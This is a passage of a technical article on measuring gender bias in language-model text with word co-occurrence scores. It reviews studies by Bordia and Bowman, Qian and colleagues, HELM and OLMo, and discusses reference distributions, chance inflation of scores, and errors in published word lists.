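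The two figures are compatible because the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. For Penn Treebank the spreads are nearly the same, so the low slope must come mostly from a weak correlation of about 0.44. The correlations for the other two corpora are about 0.35 and 0.30. These figures are approximate because Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the line. The models' text was nearly as lopsided as the training text in two of the three cases, but the lopsided words were largely different.

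A slope below 1 shows that, on average, a word's score in the training text carried over only in part. It doesn't show that the generated text, or any given word in it, was less biased. Chance alone can lower the slope. If a rare word has an extreme score in the training text because of a few sentences, the generated text is unlikely to repeat that score, and the line becomes flatter. The slope also ignores any shift that affects all words equally. If a model moved every word's score the same distance towards the male side, the slope would be exactly 1.

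Many words, including occupations, can have amplified gender associations even when the slope is only 0.22. In the CNN/Daily Mail text, "barrister" went from −1.35 in training to −2.00 in the generated text, "supervisor" from −0.66 to −0.92, and "designer" from 0.73 to 0.80. Every word in the paper's lists of examples, for both corpora that it covers, was further from zero in the generated text than in the training text. Bordia and Bowman selected these words, so the lists don't indicate the average change. They describe their results on amplification as mixed.

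### What the penalty did

Bordia and Bowman then tried to reduce the bias by adding a penalty during training. The differences between a model's vectors for pairs such as "man" and "woman" indicate the directions that encode gender, and the penalty grew when the vectors of other words pointed in those directions. They varied the penalty's weight, and the table shows the weight that gave the lowest mean absolute score in the fixed window. They use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a rough measure of fluency, so lower is better.

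| Corpus and penalty weight | Mean absolute score, fixed window | Slope, fixed window | Perplexity | Mean absolute score, decaying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 0.01 | 0.74 to 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.31 | 62.56 to 62.83 | 2.23 to 2.56 |
| WikiText-2, 0.01 | 0.70 to 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.20 | 67.67 to 67.78 | 3.48 to 1.88 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, 0.5 | 0.51 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.14 | 118.01 to 116.19 | 0.43 to 0.79 |

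In the fixed window, a moderate penalty lowered the scores on all three corpora with almost no loss of fluency, and perplexity improved on CNN/Daily Mail. The trade-off between bias and perplexity that Bordia and Bowman describe is hardly visible at these settings. Larger weights undid the gains, and at a weight of 1.0 the mean absolute score on every corpus was higher than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to the model becoming unstable.

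Bordia and Bowman report that the averages with decaying weights follow the same pattern, but their figures in the last column match it only for WikiText-2. On the other two corpora the same penalty raised the average, nearly doubling it on CNN/Daily Mail. The averages with decaying weights are also surprisingly high on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, at 3.81 and 3.70 for the training text, against 0.83 and 0.80 in the fixed window. A wider window should bring scores closer together, because it takes in more of the same gendered words for every target. Bordia and Bowman do not explain the difference, so the scores with decaying weights are weak evidence in either direction.

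The generated samples also show that a lower score does not necessarily mean the model treats men and women more evenly. Around the word "fragile", the model with the heaviest penalty generated fewer female words but no male ones, and the passage became mostly neutral.

### A second test of the penalty

Qian and colleagues tested the penalty again later in 2019, using their separate raw and conditional scores. They compared it with two other methods. Their own method penalises the model for giving different probabilities to the two words of a pair such as "he" and "she". The other trains the model on the original text plus a copy with all the genders swapped. They trained a similar network on about 8 million words of Daily Mail articles and generated 10,000 texts of 500 words with each version.

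| Text | Raw bias | Conditional bias | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.340 | 0.213 | not given |
| Generated, no correction | 0.531 | 0.282 | 1.42 |
| Generated, Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 0.381 | 0.329 | 1.03 |
| Generated, Qian and colleagues' penalty (weight 1) | 0.218 | 0.153 | 1.05 |
| Generated, gender-swapped copy added | 0.208 | 0.149 | 1.04 |

Bordia and Bowman's penalty reduced the raw bias by 28 per cent but increased the conditional bias by 17 per cent. The model had learned to mention women nearly as often as men, which alone lowered the raw scores, but the links between particular words and one gender became somewhat stronger. Researchers who reported only the raw score would have wrongly concluded that those links had weakened. In another test, Qian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to male and female words after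 openings such as "The doctor is a". That gap was also wider with the penalty (1.86) than without it (1.45). The other two methods lowered both co-occurrence scores.

The uncorrected model also amplified the bias in its training text, by 56 per cent on the raw score and 32 per cent on the conditional one. Qian and colleagues write that Bordia and Bowman had found amplification too, but this is hard to reconcile with the fixed-window averages, all three of which were lower in the generated text. The two experiments used articles from the same collection and similar models, yet their results differ on whether the generated text was more biased than its source. The minimum of 20 co-occurrences may explain part of this, because it removes the rare words with extreme scores. The average for the training text in Qian and colleagues' study is less than half of Bordia and Bowman's figure for CNN/Daily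 Mail. But the studies also used different formulas and amounts of text, so it is impossible to say how much the minimum contributed.

### The score in current software

Developers still use the version with decaying weights. The LangFair package includes it with a default of 0.95, and CVS Health describes it in the documentation as a ratio of conditional probabilities. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024), since revised to cover newer systems, reports it alongside HELM's association score for five models from OpenAI and Google. Each model gave about 25,000 responses to each of five sets of prompts.

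The log-ratio scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst score of the five models on both measures when it continued harmless sentence openings (0.827 and 0.406), and the best on both when it summarised conversations (0.413 and 0.290). Bouchard considers the co-occurrence measures more stable across prompts than a program that classifies whole texts as stereotyped or not. But Gemini's log-ratio score halved when the task changed, so it is a poor basis for calling one model more biased than another in general.

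The earlier studies by Bordia and Bowman and by Qian and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the word scores. Bouchard's formula instead averages the signed scores, so male and female associations can cancel out. LangFair users can avoid this by requesting each word's score separately, which is an option but not the default.

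## What should the counts be compared with?

HELM's scores and the raw log ratio both treat an even split between male and female words as unbiased. Researchers can choose another reference distribution, which can change the size of a score and even which gender seems under-represented.

Suppose 60 per cent of the gendered words in a model's texts about nurses are female. Compared with an even split, that share is too high, and the score is 0.10. But 87.8 per cent of registered nurses in the United States in 2024 were women, according to *Registered nurses*, a page on Data USA, a website of public statistics. Compared with that figure, 60 per cent is too low, and the score is 0.278. If the developer retrained the model and the female share of gendered words rose to 70 per cent, the first score would worsen to 0.20 and the second would improve to 0.178.

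The table adds three other references that researchers could use. The shares in its last three rows are invented.

| Reference | Female share for nurses | Score of texts with 60% female words | Female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.10 | too many |
| US registered nurses, 2024 | 87.8% | 0.278 | too few |
| People's ratings of the job | 83.3% | 0.233 | too few |
| Human-written stories | 70% | 0.10 | too few |
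| The model's training data | 55% | 0.05 | too many |

Comparing the counts with equal shares or with human-written stories gives the same score here, but for opposite reasons. The references are also useful for different questions. Workforce shares help assess whether a text is accurate, ratings help assess whether it follows a stereotype, and human writing and training data help assess whether the model has made an existing skew worse. None of these comparisons can establish what the shares should be.

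### Is the text accurate?

Workforce statistics are the natural check on accuracy because they record who does each job. In 2025 women were 20.3 per cent of software developers in the United States, 25.9 per cent of surgeons and 42.9 per cent of lawyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. A model that made every surgeon in its stories a man would score 0.259 against these figures. The stories as a set would be inaccurate if they were meant to depict American surgeons as they are, even though no single story about a male surgeon would be.

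One difficulty is that the scores are based on counts of words, while the workforce statistics are based on counts of people. Suppose 87.8 per cent of a model's nurses are women, as in the workforce. Each text has three gendered words for the nurse and two for a patient, who is equally likely to be male or female. About 73 per cent of the gendered words are then female, so the model scores 0.15 even though its share of female nurses matches the workforce.

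The statistical categories don't always match the occupation words either. Women are 97.1 per cent of preschool and kindergarten teachers but 56.5 per cent of secondary school teachers. If 75 per cent of the gendered words in texts about a "teacher" were female, that share would be too low for the first job and too high for the second. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only about 8,000 mathematicians and gives no share of women for them, so HELM's example has no reference figure in this table. The table also has no figures for "saint" and "assassin", which are on HELM's list of professions.

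Workforce shares differ between countries and change over time, so a researcher has to pick a country and a year. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses American statistics because the training data in the study was over 98 per cent English and drew heavily on Western countries. Those statistics suit the data, but they are less suitable when someone in Nigeria or India asks a model trained on it for a story in English.

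### Does the text follow a stereotype?

People's beliefs about a job can differ from the facts, and ratings measure the beliefs. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, compared model-written stories with both workforce data and ratings from a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe. Participants in that study had rated how male or female occupations seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages:

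male share = (rating − 1) / 6 × 100%

A rating of 4 becomes 50 per cent male, and a rating of 2 becomes 16.7 per cent male, or 83.3 per cent female. The 83.3 per cent is the invented figure for nurses in the table above.

Converting the ratings into shares of men is convenient but doubtful. Someone who gives nursing a 2 probably means that the job seems feminine, not that one nurse in six is a man. The ratings are better evidence of how jobs rank by how male they seem than of the exact share of men in any one job.

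The lower the score in this comparison, the more closely the model's shares match the stereotype in the ratings, so a score of zero is not a success.

Across the 106 occupations that Chen and colleagues used, the median male share was 47.3 per cent in the workforce data and 56.5 per cent in the ratings. The ratings therefore made the typical job seem more male than it was, but some of the gap may reflect real change, because the ratings are about 20 years older than the workforce data.

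For each of ten models, they subtracted the reference's male share from the model's for every occupation and averaged the signed differences. Switching from workforce data to ratings moved every model's average by the same 5.4 percentage points, because only the reference's average changed. The choice of reference therefore cannot change which model looks more male on this signed measure, but it can change how models rank on HELM's distances. In the nurse example, the model with 60 per cent female words is closer to equal shares than the one with 70 per cent, but further from the workforce share.

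### Does the model add to the skew in human writing?

Comparing the counts with those from human-written text avoids the mismatch between counting words and counting people. A researcher can run the same program on a thousand stories by people and a thousand by a model, so patients, relatives and bus drivers are included in both counts. Film and television offer a similar comparison for fictional characters.

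The objection to using human writing as the baseline is that it is skewed too. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. A model that matched Wikipedia would score zero and still mention few women. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a survey of test material, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem with tests built from natural text. The text may already contain social bias, which makes it hard to tell whether a skew comes from the model or the data. It is also not obvious that models should be held to the same standard as human writers. In a discussion of dialect, Liang and colleagues repeat Rauh and colleagues' point that the norms for models and people need not be the same, since the harm depends partly on who or what is speaking.

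The model's training data is a more specific reference. If the generated text is more skewed than the data, the model has amplified the skew. Few developers release their data, so Thaler and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. For each of 220 occupations, they took a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that shared a sentence with the occupation. They then collected over three million responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ..." from three versions of the model. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the other two had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and preferences.

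The table gives their association scores, with equal shares as the reference.

| Text | Average association score | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (Dolma) | 0.25 | male |
| Base model | 0.35 | male |
| After training on example answers | 0.21 | more balanced |
| After further training on preferences | 0.25 | female |

The training data and the final model both score 0.25, but only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in the data, while the final model over-represented women in most occupations. Someone who compared only the scores would wrongly conclude that training had not changed the bias.

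To measure amplification directly, Thaler and colleagues subtract the female share in the training data from the female share in the generated text, and average the result over occupations:

amplification = average of (female share in generated text − female share in training data)

The formula measures a shift towards women, although they describe positive values as amplification of bias and negative values as the reverse. Women were scarcer in the base model's output than in the data, so its value is negative, yet the paper reasonably concludes that this model amplified the bias. Because the formula averages signed scores, opposite shifts also cancel out. If the female share falls from 20 to 10 per cent for engineers and rises from 70 to 80 per cent for nurses, both jobs become more stereotyped but the average is zero. Bordia and Bowman's slope would register that change.

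The two shares also use different units. The training-data share is based on co-occurrences within sentences, while the generated-text share is based on whole responses, and the researchers kept only responses whose gendered words were all of one gender. Part of the measured amplification could come from this difference.

A post-trained model has learned from several collections of text, so it is not clear which one should be the reference. The example answers used for OLMo 7B were 61 per cent male. The preference data, which pairs each preferred answer with a rejected one, also leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8 per cent in the preferred answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. Yet the final model leaned female. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid the more stereotyped, rejected answers. If so, neither the preferred nor the rejected answers are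 a suitable reference by themselves, because the model learned from the contrast between them.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found a similar puzzle in OLMo 3, a later model in the same family. In the example answers used to train it, female words were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, a female share of about 52 per cent. But mentions of the 15 occupations they studied were mostly male. The same data therefore leans female as a reference for representation but male as a reference for occupations. Neither result explains why the model wrote about women more often after training on these answers.

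Even a perfect measure of amplification would leave out any imbalance the model inherited from its training data. If 95 per cent of the engineers in the training data are men and 95 per cent of the engineers the model writes about are men, the model has not amplified the imbalance, but its readers still see very few female engineers.

### Should text mirror the workforce?

Researchers who use the same measures disagree about what the shares should be, or decline to say. Liang and colleagues use equal rates as their reference but allow others. Gadhia and colleagues compare their results with American workforce data but call it a reference point, not a target that models should match. Chen and colleagues come closer to treating the workforce as a standard. They warn that a surplus of female characters may be an overcorrection that misrepresents who does which job, though they accept that it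 might challenge old stereotypes.

The dispute mainly concerns occupations. It hardly matters for text as a whole, since women and men each make up about half of the population. Comparing with equal shares requires no employment data, works for any job, country or year, and doesn't treat the present division of labour as a standard. But an accurate description of an unequal occupation then counts as biased. For example, a model whose gendered words for nurses were 87.8 per cent female would score 0.378.

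Equal shares can also hide a shortage of women. The training data that Thaler and colleagues studied scored only 0.09 for healthcare practitioners, which means that on average at most about 59 per cent of the gendered words were female, whereas women were 75.3 per cent of that workforce in 2025. The researchers point out that female-dominated fields scored well because women were scarce in the data overall, which lowered their share in these fields towards a half.

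The argument for comparing the counts with workforce shares is that the shares are facts, and text in which half the nurses are men gives an inaccurate picture to a reader who wants to know what a hospital is like. But the shares are partly the result of people being kept out of some jobs and steered into others. Text that matches them presents that result as normal to readers who may be choosing a career.

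The distance formula causes another problem. This table compares three imaginary models that write only about nurses and software developers, using the American shares given above.

| Model | Female share, nurses | Female share, developers | Score against equal shares | Score against the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotype every time | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Matches the workforce | 87.8% | 20.3% | 0.34 | 0 |
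| Splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.34 |

When the counts are compared with the workforce, a model that never writes about a male nurse or a female developer scores about twice as well as one that splits each job evenly between men and women. This is because the formula measures differences in percentage points, and in a lopsided job the minority's share is already only a few points from zero. A workforce reference therefore penalises exaggerating a stereotype much less than ignoring it, which is strange for a measure of stereotyping.

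The better reference depends on what the text is for. Workforce shares suit text meant to describe a real labour market, such as sample employee records. Equal shares are easier to defend for stories, school exercises and other text where the writer is free to choose people's genders, provided the researcher presents equality as a value judgement and not as a finding. Researchers can also publish the female share for each occupation and let readers choose the reference.

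## How much of a score comes from chance and from the choice of words?

Even a model with no preference for either gender almost always scores above zero, because its text rarely contains exactly equal numbers of male and female words. The part of the score that comes from chance shrinks as a researcher counts more text, but errors in the word lists remain because the program applies the same lists to every text.

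### How small counts raise the score

Suppose each gendered word in a model's output is independently equally likely to be male or female. If an occupation occurs with only one gendered word, the shares are 100 and 0 per cent, and the occupation scores 0.5, the maximum. With two words, half of all cases have one word of each gender and score 0, and the other half have two words of the same gender and score 0.5, so the expected score is 0.25.

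Four coin tosses have 16 equally likely sequences. Two of them give four words of one gender (score 0.5), eight give three of one and one of the other (0.25), and six give a tie (0):

expected score = (2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 + 6 × 0) / 16 = 0.19

For any even number of words, the expected score is half the probability of an exact tie. For larger numbers it is close to 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of words, so halving it takes four times as many words.

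| Gendered words found with the occupation | Expected score of an even-handed model | Split that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75 to 25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 69 to 31 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 62 to 38 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 59 to 41 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 54 to 46 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 51 to 49 |

The association score averages these distances over occupations, but averaging does not remove the error. A distance cannot be negative, so an accidental surplus of male words in one occupation does not cancel an accidental surplus of female words in another. Suppose a model writes about 100 occupations and is equally likely to use male and female words for each. Five occupations occur with 100 gendered words each, 20 with ten each and 75 with two each. The expected association score is 0.21, the same as if every occupation had a 71 to 29 split. The expected representation score for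 the same 850 words is about 0.01.

Chance inflates the scores of even-handed models most, which makes models look more alike than they are. With two gendered words per occupation, a model whose gendered words are 80 per cent male has a true distance of 0.30 and an expected score of 0.34. An even-handed model has a true distance of 0 and an expected score of 0.25. The true distances differ by 0.30, but the expected scores differ by only 0.09.

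Models that write shorter texts can also look more biased. Suppose two models are both even-handed, but one uses four gendered words per occupation and the other, which gives longer answers, uses 20. Their expected scores are 0.19 and 0.09, so the first model could seem twice as biased only because its answers are shorter.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved a similar result for measures of how much a model's accuracy varies between groups of people, such as age groups. All six measures they simulated overstated the true variation, and the error grew as they divided the same 5,000 people into more, smaller groups. They did not study word counts, but their argument for the average absolute deviation also applies to the association score, because both scores average the sizes of differences and ignore their signs.

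Their remedy is to work with squared differences and subtract the part that chance is expected to contribute. For word counts, the equivalent for an occupation with n independent gendered words is:

corrected squared distance = (male share − ½)² − (male share × female share) / (n − 1)

With two gendered words, the corrected value is −0.25 for a tie and +0.25 if both words have the same gender. Both outcomes are equally likely for an even-handed model, so the average is 0, as it should be. A researcher would average the corrected values over all occupations with at least two gendered words, including the negative values, and only then take the square root.

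### Ten pronouns can describe one person

The table's values are calculated as if each gendered word were a separate coin toss, but a writer who has called a character "he" will normally keep doing so. If a story about a plumber uses "he" ten times for the same man, only the first use is like a coin toss, and the other nine follow from it. The expected score for this story is 0.5, not the 0.12 the table gives for ten words. Ten such stories contain 100 gendered words but only ten separate tosses, so their expected score is 0.12 instead of 0.04.

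Most texts fall between these extremes because they mention more than one person. Survey statisticians use a formula for data that come in clusters:

effective number of words = total words / (1 + (words per text − 1) × correlation within texts)

If 100 words come from ten texts and the correlation between words in the same text is 0.5, the effective number of words is about 18. Longer answers therefore reduce chance error only if they mention more people rather than repeat the same pronoun.

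A researcher can allow for this dependence by resampling whole texts, a form of bootstrapping. From 1,000 stories, the program draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some stories appear several times and others not at all. It computes the male share, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Because each story stays whole, all its uses of "he" enter or leave the sample together.

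The difference can be large. In the earlier example of ten stories about mathematicians, one long story contained all 42 male words, and the male share was 70 per cent. Treating the 60 words as independent gives an interval of 58 to 82 per cent, which seems to show a clear male skew. But if the program resamples whole stories, it leaves out the long one about 35 per cent of the time, and the male share is then zero. Other samples contain it two or three times. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 90 per cent, so these ten stories reveal almost nothing about the model's tendency. (If the stories came from several differently worded prompts, the researcher should resample the prompts as well, since stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other.)

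Resampling does not correct the inflated average. Each new sample adds chance variation to the variation already in the data, so the interval forms around a number that is too high. In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, 100 groups had the same true accuracy, but ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for the variation between groups missed the true value, zero, in all 1,000 runs. Subtracting the expected chance variation once was not enough. After a second correction, for the variation added by resampling, the intervals included zero in 99.7 per cent of runs. For word counts, it is simpler to resample the male share of each occupation, which chance can move up or down and so does not inflate in this way.

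Another way to reduce dependence is to count passages instead of words. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, take each three-sentence passage that mentions an occupation and assign it to a gender only if it contains words from that gender's list and none from the other's. Ten uses of "he" in a passage then count once. They write that HELM uses their measures as its defaults, but HELM's association score adds up words, so it counts every repetition. Their rule ignores every passage that mentions both men and women, but in a pilot test on Wikipedia, they found that it made the assignments more accurate and lost few relevant passages.

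### Minimum counts, intervals and tests

The simplest remedy for small counts is to leave out rare words, as Qian and colleagues did by requiring more than 20 co-occurrences with gendered words. This removes the worst cases, but chance still affects the scores of the remaining words. A word with 21 co-occurrences and no real lean has an expected HELM score of 0.09. On the log-ratio scale that Qian and colleagues used, its expected absolute score is about 0.36, higher than the average of 0.340 they measured for their training text. Most of their words were presumably more common, but chance may still have contributed a good deal to that average.

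Their minimum is also a number of co-occurrences, so a word can reach it in a handful of texts. A minimum number of texts would be a better safeguard. With any minimum, though, the score describes only the common occupations. An occupation would need about 400 independent gendered words to bring its expected chance score below 0.02.

The examples of amplified bias that Bordia and Bowman published show why some minimum is necessary. They list 14 words that became more female in text generated by their Wikipedia model. Five of the 14, including "cousin" and "talent", have a score of exactly 0.88, and 1.58, 1.80 and 2.27 occur twice each. The gaps between 0.88 and the other three values match the logarithms of 2, 2.5 and 4. Scores repeat like this when they come from very small counts, such as two, four, five or eight female words for a single male one. If these scores do, a few sentences could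 account for most of the amplification in these examples.

A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. Valentini and colleagues derive one for the mutual-information score by treating it as approximately the logarithm of an odds ratio, a standard statistic for a table of four counts:

95% interval = score ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of times the occupation occurs near female and near male words, and c and d are the numbers of other words near female and near male words. Usually c and d are so large that they barely affect the margin. In the invented corpus used earlier, "engineer" occurs near 6 female and 14 male words, out of 6,000 and 14,000 neighbours. Its score is 0, and the margin is 1.96 × √(1/6 + 1/14), or 0.96.

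| Word | Near female words | Near male words | Score | 95% interval | Interval as a ratio, female to male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "engineer" | 6 | 14 | 0 | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.38 to 2.6 |
| "engineer", corpus ten times as large | 60 | 140 | 0 | −0.30 to 0.30 | 0.74 to 1.35 |
| "nurse" | 9 | 3 | 1.95 | 0.64 to 3.25 | 1.9 to 26 |

The score for "engineer" is 0, but its interval is wide enough that the word could be 2.6 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones, or the reverse, so an association with gender can't be ruled out. The interval for "nurse" excludes 0, so its association is statistically significant, although the size is very uncertain. The formula treats every co-occurrence as independent, so the true intervals are wider than calculated when one text supplies several of the counts.

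Precision also affects comparisons with the workforce. Valentini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between their scores and the share of women in each occupation. It rose to 0.79 when they gave more weight to the more precisely measured occupations. In their second test, on first names used by both men and women, the same weighting lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.75.

Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, an even-handed model would appear significantly biased on about five occupations out of 100, and an audit that reported only those five would look convincing. Valentini and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported results. The researcher ranks the p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no association) from smallest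 to largest. With 100 occupations, the threshold is 0.0005 for the first and rises by 0.0005 with each rank. The researcher finds the last p-value that is below its own threshold and reports that occupation and all those ranked before it.

After this correction, the scores for most of the occupations that Valentini and colleagues tested still differed significantly from zero. They also ran a permutation test on word vectors, which shuffles words between the male and female lists and checks how often a random division gives a score as extreme as the real one. Only two occupations passed, which the researchers attribute to the short lists of eight words each. The tests also treat different things as random. The odds-ratio test checks whether the association could be due to chance in which sentences are in the corpus, while the permutation test checks whether it depends on how the words are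 divided between the lists. An association can therefore pass the first test and still depend on the word list.

### Mistakes in published word lists

HELM's female list, which Bommasani and Liang print in full, contains "femen" where the male list has "males". The intended word was presumably "females". With these lists, the sentence "The trial enrolled 50 males and 50 females" is counted as having one male word and no female words.

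The effect on ordinary prose is small, because most gendered words are pronouns. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts of 16 gendered words in English Wikipedia. The words total 24.8 million male and 8.4 million female, a male share of 74.8 per cent, and about 92 per cent of them are pronouns. If "females" were as common as "female", which is probably an overestimate, including it would reduce the male share to 74.1 per cent and HELM's representation score from 0.248 to 0.241. The error could be much larger in medical or biological writing, where "males" and "females" often replace pronouns.

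HELM's list of professions has more serious faults. It includes "acquaintance", "citizen" and "teenager", which are not professions, and "confesses", which is a verb. Other terms specify a gender, such as "actress", "businessman", "dad" and "nun". Of roughly 290 terms, 17 end in "-man" and only one, "businesswoman", ends in "-woman".

A strong link between "businessman" and male pronouns reflects the word's meaning rather than a stereotype, yet it raises the association score. Bommasani and Liang's automated counts for Wikipedia give "businessman" a distance of 0.34 towards men and "businesswoman" one of 0.45 towards women. About 27 terms on the list have a gender built into their meaning. If they averaged 0.40 and every other term were balanced, the association score would be about 0.04. If the other terms averaged 0.20, the gendered ones would raise the score to about 0.22. The effect could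 be larger for a model that uses few of the neutral terms, because the gendered ones would then make up more of the average. The gendered terms could be removed without losing any evidence of stereotypes about occupations.

Researchers often copy word lists from one project to another. CVS Health's *langfair.constants.word_lists* describes the lists in the LangFair package as adapted from HELM's. Anyone who uses them should read them first.

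The appendix of Bordia and Bowman lists "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones for all three of their corpora. This looks like a slip, because the plurals "husbands" and "wives" are on the expected sides wherever they appear. The appendix presents these words as the pairs that define the gender direction for the training penalty. The swap does not affect the penalty, because the calculation uses the line along which two vectors differ, regardless of their order.

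If Bordia and Bowman counted with the lists in their appendix, the swap of "wife" and "husband" would exaggerate associations. "His wife" would count as two male words and "her husband" as two female words, when each phrase should count as one of each. Suppose "doctor" occurs near 14 male and 6 female pronouns, three uses of "wife" and one of "husband". The correct totals are 15 male and 9 female words, which give a raw log ratio of −0.51. The swapped lists give totals of 17 and 7 and a ratio of −0.89. It is unclear whether Bordia and Bowman used the swapped lists. They exclude gendered words from scoring but publish a score for "wife", which suggests that they counted with different lists.

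### How much the choice of list matters

Even lists without mistakes can produce different results. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of words, which they call "seeds", from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear. Some lists contained the association they were supposed to detect. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test using it would find a link between women and housework in almost any text.

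Antoniak and Mimno illustrated how much the choice of words could matter with a hypothetical scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word vectors on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history books and biographies, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The results for romance were similar across the lists, but those for history and biography varied widely. The gap between the two genres ranged from almost none to large, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper's list they used.

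Earlier studies they review found similar problems with word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone could choose words to produce a desired result on the Word Embedding Association Test, which works properly only if the paired words are about equally frequent. In the same year, Sedoc and Ungar found that names and pronouns can give different results, and that a list meant to capture gender sometimes captures age instead.

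These experiments used vectors, and counts may be less sensitive to the choice of words. A vector method typically gives every word on a list the same weight, so a rare word such as "heroine" matters as much as "she". In a count, "she" dominates because it is so common. Bommasani and Liang tested sensitivity to word choice by cutting their gendered lists from 20 words to random selections of five or three. For automated counts in Wikipedia, the rank correlation with the original results was 0.88 with five words and 0.85 with three. This is fairly reassuring about the order of the occupations but weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since a list that raised every score by 0.1 would still give a correlation of 1. Random selections from one list also cannot show the effect of words that the whole list lacks, such as "wife" and "husband", which are missing from HELM's.

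Lists of equal length may still cover the two genders unequally. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses 21 words for each gender. "Her" in the female list corresponds to both "him" and "his" in the male list. The female list also includes "pregnant", which has no male counterpart, so each use of it would count as an extra female word. The study repeats its analysis with two other lists, one of pronouns and family roles and one of first names. Antoniak and Mimno recommend this kind of check, along with publishing every list in full and explaining where it came from.

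### Window size and word frequency

A wider context window takes in more gendered words, which reduces the chance error, but more of those words describe someone other than the person in the occupation. Suppose an occupation has 6 gendered words within five places and 18 within 15 places. An even-handed model's expected score is then 0.16 with the narrower window and 0.09 with the wider one. A researcher who compares two studies with different windows could mistake this difference for a difference in bias.

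Bommasani and Liang looked for the best passage length by comparing automated counts with human judgements of which gender a passage associated with each of eight professions. The rank correlation was 0.73 for passages of one sentence, 0.81 for two, and 0.90 for three, four or five. Another measure of agreement, R², was highest at three sentences (0.88), so they chose that length. With only eight professions, a change in the order of one or two could account for much of the difference between the rank correlations. Two of the eight were "businessman" and "businesswoman", for which the counts would agree with a human reader at almost any passage length.

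Frequency can also distort a score when no association exists. In 2023, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia at random. This kept each word's frequency but destroyed every real link between words, so a sound measure should find no bias. Two common kinds of word vectors still gave frequent words a male lean, and one of them gave rare words a female lean. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the vectors pick up the difference in frequency between male and female words. For example, "he" appears 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million times.

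The count-based mutual-information score showed no clear trend with frequency in the shuffled text, though it leaned slightly male throughout. In the original text, its values varied more for rare words, as one would expect from small counts. Valentini and colleagues excluded words that occurred fewer than 100 times and used a smoothing value of only 0.01, which does little to moderate extreme scores. For a word that occurs once near a female word and never near a male one, adding 0.01 to both counts gives a raw log ratio of 4.6, or about 100 to 1. Adding 1 instead gives 0.69, or 2 to 1.

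## What do the counts misread or leave out?

The program only matches words, without determining whom they refer to or what the rest of the sentence means. Even a perfect word list and a million generations would not fix this. The table shows how HELM's lists would score nine invented sentences if each were the only text that mentioned the occupation.

| Sentence | Male and female words | Score | What a reader understands |
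|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician phoned his mother. | 1 and 1 | mathematician: 0 | The mathematician is a man. |
| The mathematician thanked her secretary. | 0 and 1 | secretary: 0.5, female | The secretary could be anyone. |
| I am a mathematician, and my brother is tall. | 1 and 0 | mathematician: 0.5, male | The narrator could be anyone. |
| Maria became a mathematician. | 0 and 0 | mathematician: none | The mathematician is a woman. |
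| A nurse does not have to be a woman. | 0 and 1 | nurse: 0.5, female | The writer rejects the stereotype. |
| "Only a man can be a plumber," said the child, and everyone laughed. | 1 and 0 | plumber: 0.5, male | The writer mocks the stereotype. |
| The male nurse checked the chart. | 1 and 0 | nurse: 0.5, male | This nurse may be an exception. |
| Sam, a non-binary plumber, thanked their brother. | 1 and 0 | plumber: 0.5, male | The plumber is non-binary. |
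| The plumber scratched a thick beard. | 0 and 0 | plumber: none | The plumber is probably a man. |

### Words about someone else

If a text mentions a mathematician who phones his mother, the mathematician is clearly a man, but "mother" offsets "his" in the count. Mentioning a straight character's partner has the same effect, because it adds words of the opposite gender.

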